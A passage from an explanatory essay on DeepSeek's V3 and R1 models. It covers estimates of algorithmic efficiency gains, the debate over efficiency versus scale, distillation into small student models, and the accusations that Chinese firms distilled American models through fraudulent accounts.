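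Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, which came to 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models that differ in size but share a recipe, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

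The uncertainty is very large, mostly because of k. The estimate is 4 with the Llama 2 models alone and 20 with the Llama 3.1 models alone. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Other published estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Epoch AI's review gives a guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50, and adds that the guess might change from day to day.

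One of the higher estimates in that review comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. He estimated how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, his median was a 16-fold fall per year and his weighted average was nearly 60-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Followers can be faster than leaders because they know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of stronger models. Some of the measured speed may be illusory, since developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

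The table applies five of these rates to V3, using a gap of 7 to 10 months between the runs and Amodei's factor of two for lower quality.

| Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Estimate | Saving to expect in V3 compared with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times | Amodei's former team, 2020 | About 3 times |
| 2.8 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4 to 5 times |
| 4 times | Amodei | 4.5 to 6 times |
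| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 6 to 9 times |
| 16 times | Scher's median | 10 to 20 times |

Amodei's vague figure for Sonnet's cost could mean $20 million to $40 million, which would make V3's final run 4 to 7 times cheaper. That would put V3 ahead of the slow 2020 estimate, about on trend for the middle estimates and behind Scher's. Amodei's conclusion holds up fairly well, although he supplied two of the inputs himself. Without his allowance for quality, the expected savings halve, and V3 is somewhat ahead of his fourfold trend. DeepSeek's own tests showed V3 about level with Sonnet overall, which is some reason to make the allowance smaller.

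A trend line for training efficiency should run through the most efficient models of each period. Meta's simple design for Llama 3.1 405B was not a good measure of how efficient training could be in mid-2024, so comparing V3 with it makes V3 look far ahead of trend. V3 came out only five months after Llama, and a fourfold yearly trend would predict an efficiency gain of less than twofold in that time, but the difference between the two models was elevenfold.

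A more basic objection is that some of these rates count the same progress twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author claims no expertise in training language models, suggests that Amodei's fourfold rate does this. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. Someone inside the company may count this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but to an outsider, the company has only bought more chips. Multiplying that gain by the growth in chips then overstates effective compute. The objection matters less for comparisons of dollar costs, which should reflect savings from both hardware and engineering.

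The same essay cites a case in which the original and later training costs are both known. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, using a small system called nanochat. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or about 2.5 each year. The essay roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data.

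### Gains that need scale

DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. Epoch AI guesses that methods become ten times more efficient each year, which would make them about a million times more efficient over that period. But both models are Transformers, and their designs do not seem different enough to account for such a large gain. The review offers two explanations: developers have much better training data, and a few inventions may save more in larger training runs.

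*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment, tested the first explanation by combining the published model recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. It used small models, trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Changing both together raised it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is well below most estimates from large models. One possible reason is that runs this small cannot show gains that appear only at scale.

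In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those gains. They first changed the parts of a small Transformer one at a time. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older network design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap widened because the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows.

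Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and multiplied the gains relative to an LSTM:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers saves a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and training data saves 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that data should grow just as fast.
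- All the other changes that they counted, including mixture of experts, save 2.6.

Multiplied together, the efficiency gains come to a factor of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from the two changes whose benefit grows with compute. With a budget of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be a factor of about 20.

This makes the usual yearly rates hard to interpret. If developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and never improved their methods again, but kept buying chips, their efficiency would still rise every year relative to LSTMs, because each larger run would benefit more from the switch. It wouldn't rise at all relative to the Transformers of 2018. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which gain 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers.

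Larger experiments are needed to confirm their exact numbers, because their LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. They also left out inventions after 2023 and most of what happens after pre-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had analyzed published models and reached the opposite conclusion, that changes in the slope of the scaling law seemed negligible. The experiments are better evidence on this point because they vary one thing at a time, but only for models far smaller than V3.

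*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and suggests a different cause: researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they were in fact scaling up. It illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100 and A at 50, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability, but raising it to 200 adds nothing more until the developer gets more compute. If the suggested cause is right, a shortage of chips could push researchers towards methods that work well with little compute. DeepSeek is a natural place to look for this effect because it had fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals. But V3's main efficiency gain came from its mixture of experts, a design that *Pretraining progress is mostly data* lists among the inventions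 that made larger scale usable.

### Efficiency as a substitute for scale

The journalist Karen Hao, who has reported on OpenAI for years, gave a clear version of the critics' view in a thread in January 2025. She wrote that DeepSeek had shown relentless scaling to be neither the only way to develop AI nor anywhere near the best. The claim that scaling was the best route to human-level AI had, in her words, "always been more of an argument based in business than in science". The strongest form of this view, which goes further than those remarks, runs as follows:

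1. DeepSeek got the same result as American companies with far less compute.
2. Compute was therefore never the key to capable models.
3. The large clusters that these companies are building are therefore waste.

The premise is true enough if one compares final training runs and doesn't exaggerate the ratio. The weak part of the argument is the inference that compute was not the key. Yoav Goldberg, who studies language technology, told Hao that V3 was among the largest models by parameter count and was trained on an enormous dataset, so DeepSeek had simply scaled more efficiently. To support the inference, one would need evidence that V3's methods work equally well on a much smaller budget, or that a larger budget would not have improved the model, and a single training run provides neither.

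Even if the second step is right, the third does not follow, because companies also use their clusters for experiments, for serving customers and for models more capable than V3. Someone can still call this waste if they think the additional capability isn't worth the money, energy and concentration of power. Ethics critics made that judgement before DeepSeek, and it doesn't depend on DeepSeek's results. Hao's point about business motives is also fair, since companies that sell large models gain when governments and investors believe in scale. That is a reason to check their claims about scaling, but the accuracy of the measured scaling laws doesn't depend on who benefits from them.

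Akarca makes a milder, more defensible criticism in *DeepSeek exposed a fundamental AI scaling myth*, accepting that intelligence requires some level of scale but denying that scale is enough. Gundlach and colleagues would have little reason to disagree, because on their account a developer who kept scaling LSTMs would have wasted most of the compute.

### Efficiency as a complement to scale

Two OpenAI researchers responded to DeepSeek by arguing that efficiency adds to the benefits of scale. Noam Brown wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs improve the performance models get from a given amount of compute, and that scaling up compute improves it further. Stephen McAleer pointed out that reasoning models could do very well with little compute and asked people to imagine what they could do with a lot. OpenAI planned to build very large computing clusters, so both researchers had an interest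 in this conclusion.

The equation of Ho and colleagues gives rough numbers for the claim. At constant compute, a year of better methods adds about 0.3 to a model's capability. Ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, whether the methods are old or new. The capability of frontier models rose by about 0.55 a year, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the rise and additional compute for the rest, although the split is as uncertain as k.

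In this model, the gains from efficiency and scale add together. Efficiency neither replaces scale nor makes it more productive, so each further step in capability still requires ten times the compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, new methods have also raised k, so extra compute now improves capability more than it used to. If efficiency were a substitute for scale, it would lower the benefit of extra compute, and none of the measurements here suggest that it does.

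R1 seemed to be better evidence that efficiency replaces scale, because adding reasoning to V3 cost so little. Amodei attributed the low cost to the newness of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Companies had spent little on it, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected the cheap period to end as companies raised their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Reasoning models also give companies another use for compute after training. Just Security noted that these models get predictably better the longer they reason, so the number of chips can limit both how many AI workers a company runs and how good they are.

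### The rebound effect

The idea of a rebound goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised coal consumption because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call the effect a rebound when higher demand cancels part of the saving from efficiency, and the Jevons paradox when demand grows so much that total consumption rises.

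Whether efficiency raises or lowers total compute use depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the compute needed for a task falls eightfold and the price falls with it. If people then buy 20 times as much of the service, total compute rises to 20 / 8, or 2.5 times the old level, but if they buy only three times as much, it falls to 3 / 8 of the old level. In economists' terms, total use rises when the elasticity of demand is greater than one, meaning that a given percentage fall in price raises demand by a larger percentage, but elasticity can also be less than one.

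Amodei believed that demand for more capable models was strong enough to use up every saving. He told ChinaTalk that the trend of spending more to get a smarter model had outpaced the fall in costs. Ethics critics warn about the same effect. Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argued in 2025 that efficiency gains alone will not reduce AI's energy use, for the same reason that Varoquaux and colleagues gave. Amodei and these critics disagree about whether the result is desirable, but their shared argument conflicts with the strong case for substitution. A critic who uses both arguments has to say whether efficiency will make big clusters unnecessary or increase their use.

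### Spending and training compute after January 2025

The first signs did not support the investors who had sold Nvidia shares. Morgan Stanley reported after the crash that its industry contacts had not changed their plans for buying chips. Eight days after Nvidia's fall, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors it planned about $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, mostly on servers and data centres, up from about $52 billion in 2024. By October it had raised the plan to more than $90 billion.

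Rising budgets are evidence against the prediction that efficient models would make companies buy fewer chips. They are weaker evidence for a rebound, because spending was already growing fast before V3. To show that efficiency caused the increase, one would have to know what companies would have spent without it. The companies may have been following plans made in 2024.

Individual training runs also became very large. By September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* was describing frontier models as training across hundreds of thousands of chips on hundreds of trillions of tokens, whereas V3 had used 2,048 chips and 14.8 trillion tokens. The frontier figures are loose ones from a general explanation, but the difference is too big to be explained by imprecision.

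Amodei's claim that companies devote their savings *entirely* to training smarter models looks too strong. Epoch AI's review noted that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and suggested that better data was the more likely explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers were also giving up some training efficiency to make models cheaper to run. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they make frontier models smaller and train them on up to 100 times more data than would make the best use of training compute.

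## What distillation transfers from large models to small ones

Small models cost less to run than large ones, and in January 2025 DeepSeek showed how well they can reason. Alongside R1, it released six smaller models that it had trained on text from its own large ones. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion, beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. All six learned from a large model, so although some people took such models as proof that nobody needs large ones, they could equally show that someone has to train a large one first.

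### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The original method uses the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 6%, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The student learns to match all of these numbers, because training reduces

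loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × ln p_student(token)

summed over every token in the vocabulary. Even the 6% for "Sydney" is useful, since it carries information about which wrong answers are plausible.

People who use a model through a chat service usually see only its text. They can train a student on that text just as they would on human writing:

loss = −ln p_student(the token the teacher wrote)

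Training one model on text generated by another isn't strictly distillation, as Epoch AI notes, but nearly everyone in the dispute over DeepSeek calls it that. DeepSeek trained its student models only on text, although it had R1's weights.

Compression in the narrow sense shrinks the large model's own parameters, for example by storing each number with fewer bits, so it requires access to the weights. In practice, the terms "compression" and "distillation" overlap. DistilBERT, which Bender and colleagues discussed as a compressed model, was made by distillation. Someone who copies the weights gets the complete model with all its abilities, whereas a distilled student is a different network that imitates the teacher mainly on the kinds of text it was trained on. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, since the model learns from its own scored attempts.

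### R1's six students

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company assembled about 800,000 training examples. For the roughly 600,000 on reasoning, it had a partly trained version of R1 answer each problem several times, then kept only correct answers that were readable and didn't mix languages. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and translation, and many came from V3's training data. Almost half of the set was mathematics and about a quarter was code. DeepSeek used the same set to train R1 itself.

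DeepSeek then trained six models that other companies had pre-trained, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. It trained each model on the full set of examples two or three times. It did not use reinforcement learning at this stage, although it thought doing so could improve the models substantially. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

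| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
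| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many competition mathematics problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on science questions and coding. Science questions require a lot of factual knowledge, which a small network has less room to store. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without long reasoning, so part of the students' lead in mathematics comes from the general advantage of reasoning models. The base model also mattered, since the Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored slightly lower on competition mathematics than the Qwen student with 32 billion.

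Training the students was cheap. The examples average 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all, so for the 32-billion-parameter student the usual rule gives

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × (2 to 3 passes) ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of V3's training compute. If the chips ran as fast as they did for V3, the computation took 1,400 to 2,100 chip-hours, or about $3,000 to $4,000 at $2 an hour.

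These models are small only in some respects. The 32-billion-parameter student needs far less memory than R1 but only about 14% less arithmetic per token, because R1 uses just 37 billion parameters at a time. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 models, which include the student's base, on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model of this size, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3, its own flagship. DeepSeek's few thousand dollars paid only for the student's last stage of training.

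### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on mathematics, coding and science problems, using the kind of reinforcement learning that had produced R1-Zero. The model made over five million attempts in more than 10,000 training steps. The table compares the result with the distilled student and with QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba.

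| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 50.0 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 54.5 | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.9 | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning alone brought the base model to about the level of Alibaba's own reasoning model. The distilled model scored 26 points higher than the one trained by reinforcement learning alone on single attempts at competition mathematics, and 17 points higher on coding. The difference on MATH-500 is small because all three models scored close to the maximum.

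DeepSeek concluded that distilling a strong model into a small one gives excellent results, whereas training the small model through large-scale reinforcement learning instead takes enormous computing power and may produce a worse model. It also concluded that, although distillation is economical, advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

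The experiment supports the conclusion about small models fairly well, but it covers only one base model and one reinforcement learning recipe, and a better recipe might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the teacher. If R1 already exists, distillation is by far the cheaper way to get a good 32-billion-parameter model, but a developer who had to build R1 first would pay millions of dollars more. The conclusion about going further is an expectation that this experiment could not have tested, since none of the students was meant to exceed R1.

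Model size also affects how well reinforcement learning works. Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried it on a model with 7 billion parameters and on a mixture of experts with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully at competition mathematics, and both repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Yet the same paper reports that reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics to 22.3% on AIME 2024, while its ordinary chat version scored 7.9%. The most likely explanation is that heavy training on mathematics made correct attempts common enough for the model to learn from them. So there is probably no fixed minimum size, but a small model needs good prior training.

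### What the student gains

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now succeeds more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, separated these cases by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

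pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. More attempts don't help if its success rate is zero.

A model's average score can rise even as it loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 2% of the time, for an average of 26%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one never, so its average rises to 45%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the easy one.

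Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level mathematics, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

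Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter student model distilled from R1 with its base model and with a version of that base trained with reinforcement learning. The student scored well above the base however many attempts they allowed, so it could solve problems that the base could not solve in practice. They concluded that a student can learn new ways of reasoning from its teacher, while reinforcement learning in its current form mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable.

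The evidence about distillation comes from a single student model. The finding on reinforcement learning is based on many models, but most were small and had short training runs compared with R1's, so it may not hold for the largest runs. Reliability also matters a great deal in practice, because someone who asks a model for a proof wants one correct answer and may be unable to pick it out of 256 answers.

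In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) investigated what a student model learns from its teacher. They compared one of DeepSeek's distilled models with a student they trained only on answers to problems that its base model could already sometimes solve. Both students became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's could solve a meaningfully wider range of problems. Kim and colleagues infer that learning a teacher's style of reasoning makes a student more reliable, but that the range widens only when the teacher supplies new knowledge. DeepSeek's student probably also trained on far more examples, which may explain part of the difference.

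Another of their experiments shows that a student can get almost all the benefit of another model's reinforcement learning through fine-tuning alone. They applied reinforcement learning to a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 62.6% to 74.8%. When they instead fine-tuned the original base model on correct answers from the trained version, it scored 74.2%. Fine-tuning it on its own correct answers raised its score to only 63.4%. The teacher's answers therefore carried something that the base model's own correct answers lacked, even though both models were the same size.

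### The low-cost replications of early 2025

In the weeks around R1's release in January 2025, university researchers announced reasoning models that cost less than a laptop to train. Three projects got most of the attention. The NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1 ten days before R1. Jiayi Pan and colleagues, also at Berkeley, released TinyZero a few days after R1, and Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, presented s1 at the end of the month.

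| Project | Reported cost | Starting model | Source of the reasoning | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | About $450 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview | Mathematics, coding, science questions |
| TinyZero | Under $30 | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | A number puzzle and multiplication |
| s1 | Under $50 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples from a Google Gemini reasoning model | Mathematics, science questions |

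Sky-T1 and s1 are cases of distillation. The s1 run used a thousand training examples and took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. A model can hardly learn much mathematics from a thousand examples, so the base model must already have contained most of the necessary knowledge, and the examples mainly got it to reason at length. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings about reasoning style.

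TinyZero repeated R1-Zero's method on a very small scale, mainly using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Its 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations, check them and try again. This is independent evidence that such behaviour can develop without examples from a teacher model. It reveals little about reasoning in general, because a model that is good at Countdown may not be good at anything else.

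The prices leave out the same kind of cost as the popular comparisons of V3 with American models did. Sky-T1 and s1 both began with a 32-billion-parameter model whose pre-training would have taken about 2.9 million chip-hours at the speed of V3's chips, or $5.8 million at $2 an hour. They also relied on teacher models whose developers had paid for the reasoning training. The narrow tests are another reason for caution. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by more than three points. None of the three projects showed that $450 buys a model comparable to o1 or R1 for general use, although headlines sometimes suggested it.

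### Whether large models are unnecessary

The size a model needs to acquire an ability can differ from the size it needs to use it, so good small students don't show that large models are unnecessary. In competition mathematics, the students show that a surprisingly small network can hold an ability once there are good examples to learn from. DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters and its failures with smaller models suggest that acquiring the ability without such examples is much harder.

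The teacher doesn't always have to be larger than the student. Sky-T1 learned from a model of its own size, and Kim and colleagues' base model learned from a trained copy of itself. DeepSeek, however, used a very large teacher to produce the strongest students of early 2025. Every student needs a stronger model that someone has already paid to train. TinyZero had no teacher, but it started from a base model that Alibaba had trained on trillions of tokens.

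These results give some support to the ethics critics' claim that most useful work doesn't need the largest models. A school that wants help with mathematics exercises could run a student model with 14 billion parameters on its own hardware instead of R1. The student models are good evidence for this claim about which models people need to use, at least in mathematics and coding. But they provide little evidence that nobody should train large models, because each student model depends on an earlier expensive training run, and most depend on two.

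A more careful critic could argue that the world needs only a few teacher models and that it is wasteful for every company to train its own. Distillation makes that argument more plausible. But unless the companies that train the teachers release their weights, as DeepSeek did, everyone else would depend on those companies, which is the concentration of power that Varoquaux and colleagues warn about.

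Distillation gives safety researchers more reason to care about the difference in cost between the first model with an ability and later models. Training R1 took millions of dollars of computing, while distilling it into an existing 32-billion-parameter model took a few thousand. If dangerous abilities transfer as easily as competition mathematics, the high cost of the first model offers little protection once others can use its outputs. It is uncertain whether they do. A program can check answers in mathematics, so developers can easily filter out the larger model's mistakes, but the results of many dangerous tasks are harder to check.

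### The accusations of unauthorized distillation

DeepSeek distilled from its own model and let others distill from it too. Most American companies forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs of the companies' models, and they accuse Chinese competitors of doing so anyway.

In January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a competing model. In its later paper on R1, DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it used its own models and human annotators for R1's reasoning examples.

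Some technical evidence supports DeepSeek's account of R1. OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning, so ordinary customers could not have copied it directly. The experiment on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model also supports the account, because Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have contained o1's reasoning. TinyZero provides similar evidence. These findings make it plausible that reinforcement learning was enough to produce R1's reasoning, but they don't rule out that DeepSeek also used American models for other parts of the training.

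Anthropic made more specific claims. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI attributes at least 10 million of these to MiniMax, so DeepSeek accounted for a minority at most. In a June letter to two US senators, reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. According to the letter, they targeted Claude's abilities in software engineering and long autonomous tasks. By September 2026 Anthropic was accusing Alibaba of 151 million exchanges. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind these counts. Even if the counts are accurate, they don't show how much text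 the companies used for training or how much their models improved.

The US government has sided with the American companies. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, the White House warned foreign organizations in an April 2026 memo against harvesting American AI systems on an industrial scale. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" by Chinese AI developers. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also state that DeepSeek has used American models since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in January 2025, and it contradicts DeepSeek's account. The agencies advise AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information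 and alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

So far the government has mostly warned and advised. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation. Anthropic has asked Congress to penalize the practice, make it easier for American companies to share information about it, and close loopholes in the chip controls.

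The agencies also dispute V3's $5.6 million training cost. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarizes their objection, which is that the figure omits the true cost of data from distillation. It does omit the cost of data, but buying the text would have added little. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o's output in late 2024, so ten billion tokens would have cost about $100,000. If the agencies mean the research behind the teacher models, the sum is far larger, but DeepSeek never paid it. That sum belongs in an estimate of what V3 would have cost without American models rather than in V3's actual training cost.

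Some Chinese commentators reject the whole complaint. An article in the state-run Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely used compression technique and sees the accusations as an attempt to hold China back. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions when the article appeared.

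Tian is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and the American agencies call it legitimate and useful. They object to companies using false accounts to distill someone else's model against its terms of service. Tian's point about motives also has some force, since analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai observe that Anthropic's February announcement also argued for export controls on chips, which would hurt Anthropic's competitors.

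Others point out that Anthropic has faced similar complaints itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries for training. Music publishers are still suing it over song lyrics. Anyone who thinks training on other people's work is fair use has to explain why a model's outputs deserve more protection than a novel. One possible answer is that the Chinese companies broke a contract and lied about who they were, which would be wrong regardless of copyright law. The comparison is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

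### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic told the senators that distillation turns American investment into a subsidy for competitors, and the three agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap between American and Chinese models.

Epoch AI reached a similar result by asking whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. Its evidence is patchy. In mathematics, models distilled from R1 matched models with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, but on science questions the compute saving was only several-fold. The evidence on broad ability is weaker still. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models while using a sixth of the training tokens, but its method combined distillation with other improvements. OpenAI's "mini" models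 probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from and do only slightly worse on many tests. Epoch AI's analyst tentatively guesses from this evidence that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it.

"Half the gap" and "several times" may amount to the same thing. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so halving a capability gap is equivalent to taking the square root of the compute ratio:

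√10 ≈ 3.2

A company that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute would then perform as if it had about a third. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because both numbers are rough and the calculation ignores other differences between the companies.

The relatively small amount of text involved does not rule out a large effect. The agencies describe billions of tokens, which is tiny compared with V3's pre-training data, but the models distilled from R1 needed only 4.3 billion. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude if each exchange contained about 10,000. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thought this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training.

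There are good reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high, however. Distilled models tend to do better on popular benchmarks than on other tasks, so benchmark comparisons exaggerate what a student model has gained. Lambert also points out that a model that reasons well across many settings usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. A company that relied on copied answers would still have to build that training system and pay for the computing.

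Chinese companies that lost access to American models could still distill from R1 and its successors, which are free to download. American outputs therefore help them only to the extent that the best American model is a better teacher than the best open one. That advantage is probably small by now for ordinary mathematics, but it may be considerable for long autonomous software work, which Alibaba's operators allegedly targeted.

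Distillation also involves a delay, because a follower can't learn from a model until it can send that model questions, and it then needs time to train. Epoch AI notes that a company could lengthen the delay by keeping its strongest models to itself or offering them only to selected customers. If American companies do that, or block the fraudulent accounts, the effect on Chinese models released some months later would be better evidence than any of these estimates. If the gap between American and Chinese models then grew quickly, that would support the Institute for Progress's position, though a chip shortage at the same time could produce the same result.

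## Whether scale is a moat

R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and many people concluded that scale was not a moat. They meant at least three different things by it:

- *Fast imitation*: competitors can soon match the leader's present model.
- *No lasting profit*: the leader can't go on earning more than it spends, because competitors push prices down.
- *Open entry*: nobody can keep newcomers out of the field.

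Any of these can be true without the others. If rivals always need four months to match the leader's latest model, the leader can still make money from customers who want the best model available, and a newcomer without billions of dollars still can't enter the market. If five rich companies compete prices down to cost, none of them makes a profit, but the market stays closed to newcomers. R1 was direct evidence that rivals can imitate a leading model quickly, but people often cited it as evidence that leaders can't make a profit and that newcomers can enter the market.

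### The Google memo of 2023

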